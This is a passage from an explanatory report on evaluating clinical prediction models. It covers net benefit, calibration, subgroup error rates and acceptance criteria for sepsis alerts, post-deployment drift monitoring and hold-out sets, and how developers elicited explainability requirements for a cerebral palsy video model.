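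*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the general rule. If examining a patient with sepsis brings a gain *G*, and examining a patient without it brings a loss *L*, an examination is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. At the threshold the two are equal, so the loss is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the gain. This ratio is the weight on false positives:

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p / (1 − p)) / all patients

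Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, liken this to an importer's profit. True positives are the income, false positives are the costs in a foreign currency, and the weight is the exchange rate. For the Michigan alert, the results at three values of *p* are:

| Staff would examine at a risk of | Calculation per 1,000 encounters | Net benefit |
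|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 − 163 × 1/19 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 25 − 163 × 1/9 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 25 − 163 × 1/4 | −0.016 |

A net benefit of 0.007 is equivalent to finding seven patients with sepsis in every 1,000 encounters with no false alarms. Alerting nobody has a net benefit of zero. The Michigan alert matches this when 25 equals 163 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of 25/188, or about 13%. This equals its PPV, as it would for any alert with a fixed threshold. If staff think an examination is worthwhile only at a higher risk than that, the hospital would do better with no alert.

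The alert also has to be better than examining everyone, which would find all 41 patients with sepsis but also lead to 959 unnecessary examinations. Examining everyone is better only if *p* is below about 2%. At a score threshold of 14, the alert is therefore the best of the three options for staff who would act on a risk between 2% and 13%.

Raising the score threshold would probably increase PPV and make the alert useful to more cautious staff, but Dutta and colleagues found that PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold and that the model had a net benefit only at low values of *p*. Net benefit is a calculation that assumes examining a flagged patient does as much good as staff believe. It does not measure patients' health, and Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

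### Calibration, and results by patient group

When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about 10% of them develop it. AUROC does not measure calibration. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would then be told the risk was 4%.

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. At the first and lowest level, the average prediction equals the overall rate of the condition. At the second, the predictions are also neither too extreme nor too close to the average. At the third, predicted and observed risk agree at every level of risk, which a plot can show. The fourth requires agreement for every combination of patient characteristics, which is practically unachievable.

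Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between score and observed risk was five percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis. A hospital that shows staff only an alert can tolerate this gap, because it can choose the threshold from its own data. If the screen displays the score, the requirement should be stricter: "Beside each score, the system shall show the percentage of this hospital's past patients with similar scores who developed sepsis."

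Results for the whole hospital can hide differences between patient groups. Wong and colleagues compared the AUROC and typical scores by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures from that pattern. But Tuttle and colleagues' results by age show that two groups can have the same AUROC and very different error rates at the threshold the hospital uses.

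| Age | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% | 14% |

The model works equally well for the two younger groups as measured by AUROC, but it missed nearly two thirds of patients under 34 who had sepsis, compared with about two fifths of those aged 34 to 69. The youngest group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the margin of error for its sensitivity is about 13 percentage points, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With a lower threshold for younger patients, the model would detect more of these cases, and their higher PPV suggests the threshold could be lowered without causing too many false alerts. Among patients over 69, almost a third of those without sepsis triggered an alert.

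Sensitivity was 63% for white patients and 60% for Black patients, but the second figure is based on only 77 cases and could be off by 11 points in either direction. A fairness requirement should specify sensitivity and PPV for each group at the chosen threshold, with their margins of error.

### Who should set the tolerated error rate?

Data scientists often set the error rate by default. A hospital should not adopt 60% sensitivity just because Wong and colleagues used it to compare hospitals. Dutta and colleagues reported the threshold that gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this method implicitly sets *p* equal to the prevalence of the condition. With sepsis in 2.9% of visits, that means accepting about 33 false alarms for each correct alert, and a hospital could adopt this ratio without anyone having chosen it. Van Calster and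 colleagues also reject basing a threshold on a fixed minimum sensitivity, because the resulting number of false alarms varies widely between populations.

They recommend choosing the threshold on medical grounds, in consultation with clinicians. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave values of *p* from 5% to 40%. A doctor who chooses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a doctor who chooses 40% accepts three for every two. The disagreement did not matter, because the model had a higher net benefit across the whole range than operating on everyone or on no one. A sepsis team can run the same check. If Michigan's clinicians all gave values between 5% and 10%, the alert would suit them all, but if some insisted on 20%, the hospital would have to settle the disagreement before switching it on.

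Clinicians should not decide alone how to balance false alarms against missed cases, because missed cases harm patients, while nurses deal with most of the false alarms. Before an operation, a doctor can ask the patient how they weigh the risks, but a ward alert usually applies one threshold to everyone, so the hospital has to ask patients or their representatives in advance.

Managers also have a say, because they decide how many staff are available. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate the net benefit a hospital can achieve when resources are limited. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of end-of-life care, sets the threshold by the number of alerts the hospital wants. Suppose a Michigan team can examine 30 of the 51 patients flagged each day. If it picks them without regard to their scores,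 it will reach about four of the seven who have sepsis. It would probably reach more by raising the threshold until the system flagged only 30, because patients with higher scores are more likely to have sepsis.

Setting the threshold by capacity is practical, but the number of patients the system misses then depends on the staff rota. It would be better for clinicians and patients to agree on a range for *p*, for managers to state how many alerts staff can handle, and for data scientists to report the errors at each threshold that satisfies both. If no threshold does, the hospital can add staff or decide not to use the alert. A named senior clinician should approve the chosen threshold and record the expected number of missed patients.

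### From "accurate" to an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion is a test that a system must pass before a hospital or regulator accepts it. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorised in April 2024, had to achieve an AUROC above 0.75. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, it achieved 0.81 on 746 patients at three sites, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.86, so the whole interval was above the required value. A minimum AUROC does not directly limit either of the errors that the FDA identified as risks: scores that are too high, which can lead to unnecessary treatment, and scores that are too low, which can delay treatment.

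A hospital that wants a sepsis alert could replace "The model shall be accurate" with this:

"In a silent evaluation on 12 months of consecutive adult encounters at this hospital, with the alert threshold fixed in advance, the system shall raise an alert before onset in at least 50% of encounters that match version 1.0 of the hospital's Sepsis-3 query, including encounters without a valid score. At least 10% of the encounters it flags shall match the same query. The lower limit of each figure's 95% confidence interval shall reach the stated minimum."

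The 50% minimum is hypothetical. The 10% minimum follows from a *p* of 10%, because for staff who would act on a 10% risk, an alert with a PPV above 10% is better than no alert. Wong and colleagues' results did not come from a silent evaluation, but they can show how the two minimums would work. The table counts the excluded patients as missed.

| | Sensitivity, all cases (95% interval) | PPV | Result |
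|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 42% (40–44%) | 13% | Fail |
| Oregon | 51% (49–53%) | 26% | Fail |
| Emory | 54% (52–56%) | 25% | Pass |
| MetroHealth | 48% (46–50%) | 20% | Fail |

All four sites had a sensitivity of 60% in the original analysis, but only Emory passes. Oregon fails because of the confidence limit, since its true sensitivity could be as low as 49%. Vickers and colleagues would question that rule if the hospital were choosing between options. They argue that a decision-maker should generally take the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as a commuter would take the bus that is faster on average. That is sound advice for choosing between two available models, but in a purchase contract it is fairer for the supplier to bear the uncertainty, because the hospital can choose not to buy.

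The criterion covers each patient's first alert, so the hospital also needs a limit on repeats, such as "After muting, the system shall raise no more than ten alerts per 12-hour shift on a 20-bed ward."

The three sites that fail could lower their thresholds to catch more patients, as long as PPV stayed above 10%. Oregon has plenty of room to do this, but Michigan has little. To reach 50% of all cases, Michigan would have to flag at least 72% of the patients with a valid score. Michigan might do better to speed up its blood counts, so that more patients have a valid score in the first hour.

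## How can anyone tell whether the requirements still hold after deployment?

A sepsis alert that passes its acceptance test can fail the same test a year later, even if nobody changes the software. One possible reason is *drift*, a change over time in patients, data or practice that can alter a model's performance. Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance got worse in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. The paper warns against treating 91% as a forecast for medical tools.

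### Changed patients, changed tests, changed treatment

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for drift in the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They trained a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use on later records.

The Covid-19 pandemic changed the patient population, but the researchers detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. When they looked at 14 days at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that reviews only annual averages could miss such a shift.

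One hospital also changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (used to detect heart failure) and D-dimer (used to rule out blood clots). The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease then fell by 0.12. The researchers detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, even though that sounds like a bigger threat to a model. Teams can't reliably guess which changes will matter, so they have to measure the effects.

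Changed treatment is harder to deal with because the model itself may cause the change. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) give the example of QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors prescribe statins to patients with high scores, and if the drugs work, fewer of those patients fall ill than the model predicted.

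### What a hospital can see this week

A hospital can measure some things on the day they happen, without knowing which patients had sepsis. These include missing lactate results, the spread of risk scores and the number of alerts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds clinicians' overrides, IT support tickets and the time staff take to deal with each output. The Toronto team's detector also worked without outcomes. It compared the model's recent outputs with its outputs on older data and tested whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

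These signals show that something has changed, but not whether the model has got worse. Scores may rise in winter because patients are sicker. They may also stay level while the model fails for some patients, because a stable average can hide drift within a vulnerable group, as *TRIAGE* warns. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance.

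Measuring sensitivity, PPV and calibration requires confirmed outcomes, which could take a decade for a ten-year risk score. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning, for instance by checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days. A sepsis team has a shorter wait because its database query can identify cases soon after they occur. The team's main problem is the small number of cases.

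### How long it takes to notice a fall in sensitivity

Suppose a sepsis alert had a sensitivity of 0.60 at launch, and the hospital wants to know if it drops to 0.50. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50)) / (0.60 − 0.50)]² ≈ 151

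The values 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. After collecting 151 sepsis cases, the hospital concludes that sensitivity has fallen if the system flagged 80 or fewer of them. If 4.1% of encounters involve sepsis, as in the Michigan data, the hospital needs about 3,700 encounters to collect that many cases.

| Sensitivity falls from 0.60 to | Sepsis cases needed | Encounters needed | Wait at 100 encounters a week | Wait at Michigan's 1,900 a week |
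|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 600 | 14,600 | 146 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 0.50 | 151 | 3,700 | 37 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 0.40 | 38 | 930 | 9 weeks | Under a week |

Even these waits are optimistic, because they assume that sensitivity fell before the first case in the count and that the hospital tests only once. If it ran the same test every week, chance would eventually produce a false alarm. Control charts, which manufacturers developed to monitor production, limit the risk of a false alarm across repeated checks. Sepsis may also be rarer at a small hospital, since Wong and colleagues found higher rates at specialist referral centres. At MetroHealth's rate of 1.8%, a hospital with 100 encounters a week would wait 84 weeks instead of 37. At the 4.1% rate, detecting the same fall in a group making up 5% of its patients would take about 14 years.

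By the time a hospital of any size has 151 cases, the lower sensitivity will have led it to miss about 15 more patients with sepsis than before. Ten small hospitals that each monitored alone would therefore miss about 150 extra patients in total before they all had enough cases. If they pooled their data, they would have enough after about 15 extra misses in total, in under four weeks. Pooling helps only with a cause that the hospitals share, such as a supplier's update, and could hide a broken laboratory connection at one hospital.

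A small hospital should therefore not rely on a sensitivity target to detect problems. It can monitor the system's inputs closely and have a clinician review every missed case. This review is manageable because a hospital with 100 encounters a week would have about four sepsis cases, of which the system would miss fewer than two. Three misses in a row with no blood count on record would suggest a cause long before a drop in sensitivity became statistically clear.

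### When a working alert looks like a failing one

Confirmed outcomes can also mislead. In the Michigan example, 41 of every 1,000 encounters involve sepsis, and the system flags 188 patients, including 25 of the 41. Suppose the alerts lead doctors to treat infections early, and this prevents sepsis in ten of those 25. The records then show 31 cases, of which the system flagged 15. Measured sensitivity drops from 61% to 48% and PPV from 13% to 8%, although the model is as good as before.

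Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

The rate of sepsis among unflagged patients does not have this problem, as long as the model affects treatment only through its alerts. In the example, 16 of the 812 unflagged patients develop sepsis whether or not the alerts work. This is another reason to review missed cases.

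Sepsis alerts can also have the opposite effect, because they prompt cultures and antibiotics, which can make false alarms count as correct under Sepsis-3. A hospital may not know which effect is larger.

A deployed model can have good performance figures and still harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment die sooner than they would have with it. Their earlier deaths fit the model's predictions, so its AUROC goes up.

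The researchers prove that this can happen in a simplified setting, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic. Sepsis care is more complicated, because doctors already treated some patients before the alert existed. Still, the proof means that a steady AUROC doesn't guarantee a safe system.

### Silent periods, withheld alerts and causal estimates

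The simplest remedy is to measure performance before the alerts can affect anyone. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends a silent trial whose length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. This gives a baseline but can't detect later drift. To repeat the trial, a hospital would have to switch the alerts off for everyone, and the small hospital would have to do so for 37 weeks. Running a model silently beside a live one doesn't solve the problem either. In the comparison of Epic's two versions, any treatment that version 2's alerts prompted affected the results of both.

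A hospital can instead withhold scores from some patients, known as a *hold-out set*, while everyone else's doctors continue to see them. Doctors can still give the held-out patients any treatment. Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing these patients:

- A random sample represents the population best, but the patients have not agreed to take part.
- Choosing whole hospitals or districts keeps care equal within each one, but makes it depend on where a patient lives.
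- Volunteers have a choice, but they tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data may be less accurate for everyone else.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that it is often unethical not to hold patients out, because an outdated or badly retrained score harms everyone who receives it. They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, the total cost of the method grows with the two-thirds power of the population. A health system with eight times as many people therefore bears four times the total cost, or half as much per person.

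Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Without the score, doctors can still prescribe aspirin under ordinary good practice. Sepsis is a harder case because it can kill within days. To detect the fall in sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.50, a hospital would need 151 patients with sepsis in the hold-out set, about 90 of whom the system would have flagged at its original sensitivity. If alerts were withheld from 10% of encounters, Michigan would need 19 weeks to reach 151 patients, and the small hospital would need seven years.

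Chislett and colleagues generally favour hold-out sets, but accept that they may be unjustifiable where they could harm patients, even with consent. For a sepsis alert, that objection applies only if the alerts help patients, which Wong and colleagues did not test. A random hold-out set would test this, and the best time to use one is probably soon after launch, before staff rely on the system.

The remaining option is to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari and colleagues do this by calculating how many cases the model prevented. Suppose that, because of the alerts, doctors treat 50 more patients in every 1,000, and that treatment prevents sepsis in one in five of them. That makes ten prevented cases, which go back into the total:

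Corrected sensitivity = 1 − unflagged cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases) = 1 − 16 / (31 + 10) = 61%

In their simulations, the method's estimates were close to the true figures. Its weakness is that the "one in five" has to be estimated by comparing treated and untreated patients. Those groups differ because doctors treat the patients who worry them most, and no test can prove that an analysis has allowed for every difference. If the true figure were one in ten, the corrected sensitivity would be 56%, and if it were three in ten, 65%. That range is almost as wide as the fall the hospital is trying to detect. The method also handles only one prediction per encounter, whereas Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes.

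*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several monitoring procedures on simulated patients at risk of returning to hospital. A procedure that ignored the effects of treatment was sometimes one of the last to detect a real decline and sometimes the first, partly because positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went live. Assigning treatment at random sped up detection only when the decline affected the treatment that doctors otherwise gave less often. The procedure that detected declines most reliably checked whether predictions had become too extreme for any group of patients. It doesn't require random treatment, but it assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. Ansari and colleagues add that such procedures can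 reveal a change in performance but not its size.

No remedy works for every hospital. A silent trial before launch takes few enough resources to require everywhere, but hold-out sets and causal estimates need many patients and skilled statisticians. Most hospitals will have to treat measured sensitivity and PPV as reasons to investigate rather than as conclusive evidence of how well the model performs.

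### What a monitoring requirement has to contain

"The hospital shall monitor the model" is as hard to check as "the model shall be accurate". A testable version specifies what staff will measure, how often, what result triggers a response, who is responsible and what that person must do. A hospital with 100 encounters a week could write three such requirements for its sepsis alert:

| | Data feed | Alert volume | Missed cases |
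|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of laboratory results that reach the model within 30 minutes | Patients flagged per week | Patients with sepsis whom the system did not flag |
| Frequency | Hourly | Weekly | Weekly review, plus a test of sensitivity after every 151 cases |
| Trigger | Below 90% | Fewer than 10 or more than 28 | Two misses with the same cause, or 80 or fewer of 151 cases flagged |
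| Responsible person | IT manager on call | Lead sepsis nurse | Named senior doctor |
| Action | Switch off the alert and tell wards to screen by hand | Look for changes in patients, tests or software within two days | Find the cause, and suspend the alert if it endangers patients |

The range for alert volume is based on the expected 19 flagged patients a week, and chance alone would take the count outside it only once or twice a year. The 90% and two-day figures are hypothetical. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update.

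*High Time for Pathology AI* distinguishes a warning threshold from a stop threshold. A low PPV should trigger an investigation rather than an automatic shutdown, because effective treatment can lower PPV. In the example above, PPV fell to 8% because the alert was working, so a hospital that switched the alert off whenever PPV fell below its acceptance requirement of 10% would have lost a working alert. Automatic shutdown suits faults with an obvious meaning, such as a lost data feed. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to switch the alert off, and the wards need a substitute ready, because staff may have stopped screening patients themselves.

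Retraining should not be the automatic response either. If a hospital retrains its model on patients whom earlier alerts saved, the new model learns to rate similar patients as low risk. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises teams to find the cause of a decline before changing the model, and then to repeat every test they ran before launch. *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends recording each version, getting a responsible person's approval and keeping a way to return to the previous version. In the United States, regulators can approve a developer's plan for future changes in advance.

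### What hospitals do

The best figures come from a survey of US hospitals by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Of these, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% did so for most or all of them. Another 18% did not know. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same survey but also includes hospitals whose models ran outside the record system. In that wider group, 53% monitored most or all models. A third did not check most of their models in any of the three ways the survey covered: accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch.

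Even these figures may be too high. Only about half of the hospitals responded, usually through a senior IT manager, and a single check soon after launch counts the same as a weekly review.

The hospitals that would find monitoring hardest are also the least likely to do it. Chang and colleagues found that 65% of large hospitals monitored most or all of their models, compared with 47% of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. The figure was 62% for hospitals that belonged to a larger group and 38% for independent ones. This supports the case for pooling, since independent hospitals have no one to pool with unless they or their suppliers arrange it.

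In 74% of hospitals, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and in a quarter of hospitals there were four. Sharing this responsibility may bring in more expertise, but it increases the need to name the person who can switch a model off.

Suppliers rarely plan for monitoring after launch. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found such a plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Many hospitals also lack the means to test products themselves. In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 23 of the 25 health system executives interviewed said their organisations evaluated outside AI tools before deployment, but only 11 had somewhere to test them. Meanwhile, hospitals have more AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some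 form of AI in 2025, and 70% used it to predict inpatients' risks.

Monitoring does sometimes reveal problems. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues cite an analysis which found that a sepsis score increasingly overestimated patients' risk during the Covid-19 pandemic. Another case is harder to interpret. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a Covid-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC averaged about 0.70 in its first 19 weeks of use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. Without the number of cases behind each figure, nobody can tell whether the tool's performance was drifting or varying by chance.

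Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model after its release in 2018. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. The model performed poorly in outside tests. It may have been weak from the start rather than deteriorating over time, but local monitoring could have exposed the problem in either case. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using this version in August 2025.

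## How can developers find out what clinicians and patients need?

Developers can use hospital records to work out how many alerts a model would raise, but they have to learn from people what a nurse would want to see before acting on one. People often find it hard to describe how they make decisions. Two European projects used very different methods to learn what was needed. A Norwegian team watched three clinicians closely, while a breast cancer project called RadioVal consulted 148 people from several parts of the world.

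### A prediction with no explanation

Cerebral palsy, the most common physical disability in children, results from injury to the developing brain. Doctors usually diagnose it between the ages of one and two, but treatment can help more if it starts earlier, when the brain adapts more easily. Some specialists can recognise early signs in how a baby moves. In Norway, these specialists work mainly in the largest hospitals, so many families travel a long way to see one. Their skill is largely *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but struggle to put into words. One specialist said, "you get this gut feeling, this suspicion, from observing the child".

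Groos, Adde and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy*, used videos of 557 high-risk infants to build and test a model that makes the same judgement. The model tracks 19 points on the infant's body, estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from each five-second window of video, and takes the median estimate as the overall score. Among 139 infants set aside for testing, it flagged 15 of the 21 who had cerebral palsy (a sensitivity of 71%) and 7 of the 118 who did not (a specificity of 94%). Trained observers watching the videos did about as well.

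Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following the team that was turning this model into an application for clinicians (*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*). They interviewed team members eight times and sat in on ten of their meetings. One researcher spent 73 hours in scrubs with the clinicians.

The team feared that clinicians would reject a percentage with no explanation. It had already tried technical methods of explaining the model, but none had satisfied the clinicians. So the team asked them what explanations they would need to trust the system. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. They knew little about AI and were focused on their patients. Building several kinds of explanation and comparing them in a laboratory would have cost too much, so the team decided to show the clinicians predictions without explanations and note what questions they asked.

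The head of the clinic allowed a trial with ten infants, and the team recruited nine. Clinicians could see a prediction only after they had decided on the infant's further treatment. This condition limited the risk to the infants and meant that clinicians always formed their own opinion before they saw the prediction.

### From a percentage to a graph

For infant 1 the system predicted a 1% risk. The clinicians agreed, shrugged and asked nothing useful.

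The prediction for infant 2 was also 1%, but this time the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs and planned to examine the child again in three months. Hanne, a specialist in cerebral palsy, was troubled that the prediction was so much more certain than her own judgement. She asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video, to find out if it matched what she had noticed. The developers concluded that she wanted to compare the two assessments and did not need to know how the model worked.

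The developers spent three days observing clinicians to learn how they compare judgements. In one case, three clinicians disagreed about whether an infant showed signs of cerebral palsy. The one who saw signs moved the video to where she had noticed them and played about ten seconds. Her colleagues looked doubtful, so she played it again, pointing at the screen and making a questioning sound. After the third replay, both said they could see it too, and they arranged a follow-up. None of them had described the sign in words, so an interview afterwards might have revealed little, but anyone in the room could see that they settled the disagreement by finding the right few seconds of video and watching them together until everyone agreed.

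The developers built the same procedure into the application. By the time infant 3 arrived, the application showed a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could find the high-risk sections and replay them. The model already calculated these figures, so the team only had to display them. The overall prediction was 8%, and the clinicians, who had found no signs of cerebral palsy, wondered why it wasn't 0% or 1%. They saw that the graph rose in the last 30 seconds, replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when it occurs alone. Hanne said that she could now compare what she saw with what the model detected.

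For infants 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the clinicians' assessments also differed only slightly from the system's. The first serious difference was for infant 8, when the system predicted a 76% risk and the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements in more detail, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

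The team counted this as a success because the clinicians had taken a prediction seriously without automatically accepting it. The study reports no later diagnosis, so it is unknown whether this helped the infant. A false alarm was quite possible. In the test by Groos and colleagues, 7 of the 22 infants the model flagged did not have cerebral palsy (a PPV of 68%). About 15% of the infants in that test had the condition, compared with about 10% in the Norwegian screening programme, so with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV in the programme would be about 57%.

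### Requirements for checking a prediction

An *explainability requirement* states what a system must make understandable, to whom and in what situation, such as "The system shall show the clinician which body movements most influenced the score." The Norwegian developers had expected to need such requirements, but several later realised they had assumed that clinicians also wanted to know which patterns the model had found.

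Sporsem and colleagues propose the term *evaluative requirement* for what the clinicians wanted instead, a requirement that users be able to compare the system's output with their own assessment. It specifies what evidence the system must show and what users must be able to do with it to test and revise their own ideas. For this application, it could be written in a form that a tester could check in a few minutes: "The system shall show the predicted risk for each five-second window, and the clinician shall be able to replay any window from the graph."

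The term comes from *evaluative AI*, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023. Most explanation methods give users a recommendation and reasons to accept it. In Miller's approach, the system offers several possible answers with evidence for and against each, and the user decides. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) sketches a medical version, in which symptoms count for or against diagnoses such as viral or bacterial pneumonia, and the diagnoses count for or against treatments. The Norwegian graph is much simpler. It covers one condition, and clinicians have to come up with any other explanation for what the infant is doing, so the graph's apparent success does not test Miller's full proposal.

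A similar requirement for a sepsis alert might be: "Beside each alert, the system shall plot the patient's scores for the past 12 hours above the vital signs and laboratory results for the same period." A nurse could then see whether the score rose when the patient's blood pressure fell or when someone mistyped a temperature. But the Norwegian clinicians were specialists who had already examined the infant and had time to rewatch a three-minute video. A nurse responsible for many patients may have no opinion about this one yet and no time to study a graph. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge that checking predictions slows people down and that novices may need something different.

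The graph also shows only when the predicted risk was high, not why. The clinicians saw a clenched fist, but the model may have responded to something else in the same few seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians who believe that a system reasons as they do may trust its predictions too much.

Infant 3 may be an example. The clinicians wanted to know why the overall score was 8% and not 0% or 1%, and the clenched fist was probably not the main reason. If the clinic's application combined the windows as Groos and colleagues describe, the score was the median of all the windows. The last 30 seconds were only a sixth of the three-minute video, so the score would have been 8% whether the final windows showed a risk of 40% or 100%. A second requirement could reduce the confusion: "The system shall state beside the graph that the overall score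 is the middle value of all the windows."

### Trust was observed, accuracy was not

The study covers one clinic, three clinicians and nine infants. It describes what the clinicians said and did when they saw the graph. It did not measure whether their decisions became more accurate, or compare the graph with a bare percentage or a technical explanation on the same infants. Two of the four researchers were also informants, and one of them could profit if the system reaches the market. The other two collected and analysed all the data, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

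An American experiment did measure accuracy, though in a very different setting. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians who treat serious injuries. Each had to decide quickly, in 12 simulated cases, whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in some cases. In others they had a display that gathered the patient's information and highlighted abnormal values, and in the rest the same display was followed by a recommendation. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

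The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the information and the recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With the information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not prove that the recommendation caused the improvement. But it also does not support the idea that clinicians decide better when a system gives them only the information. A hospital that writes an evaluative requirement should test whether the feature improves decisions as well as whether staff like it.

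### Interviews or observation?

The Norwegian team learned a great deal by watching people work, but little by asking them questions. Sporsem and colleagues point out that this conflicts with an earlier comparison of methods. In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues (2025) asked employees of a large German IT consulting company what they wanted explained in their personnel management software. The researchers held two focus groups of six people each, conducted 18 interviews, and ran an online survey with 188 usable responses.

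In sessions that began with open questions and then offered a checklist of possible needs, interviews produced 14.8 different needs per person, compared with 4.5 in the focus group and 1.9 in the survey. The gap was smaller per hour of everyone's time, including the interviewer's. Interviews produced about 11 different needs per hour, the survey about nine and the focus group about four.

This study did not test observation, so it cannot show that interviews are better. It covered one company's office software, ran no significance tests, and counted needs without judging how much each one mattered. Judged by the number of needs alone, the Norwegian developers' three days in the clinic would seem to have achieved little, because they led to essentially one requirement.

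The two results are compatible if the timing of the questions matters more than the method. The German employees worked for a company that already used the software, and they tried it for a few minutes during the session. The Norwegian developers' first attempt failed because they asked clinicians to imagine a system unlike any they had used and say what they would need from it. Once the clinicians had used such a system, they could answer. Hanne's question about infant 2 led to the graph, and in a later interview she explained that she would be accountable for the final decision and wanted to judge each prediction for herself.

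Three studies in healthcare suggest that interviews can work before a system exists if interviewers ask only about what people already know. In *Requirements analysis for an AI-based clinical decision support system for general practitioners*, Schütze, Holtz and colleagues (2023) interviewed five German family doctors by telephone about how they currently handle patients whose symptoms have no clear cause. The researchers then turned each answer into a need, and each need into a requirement. For instance, one doctor looked at the results of web searches and found that tests had already ruled out many of the suggested diseases. The researchers derived from this a need to sort possible diagnoses by whether they had been ruled out, and then a requirement that the doctor be able to exclude diagnoses in the system.

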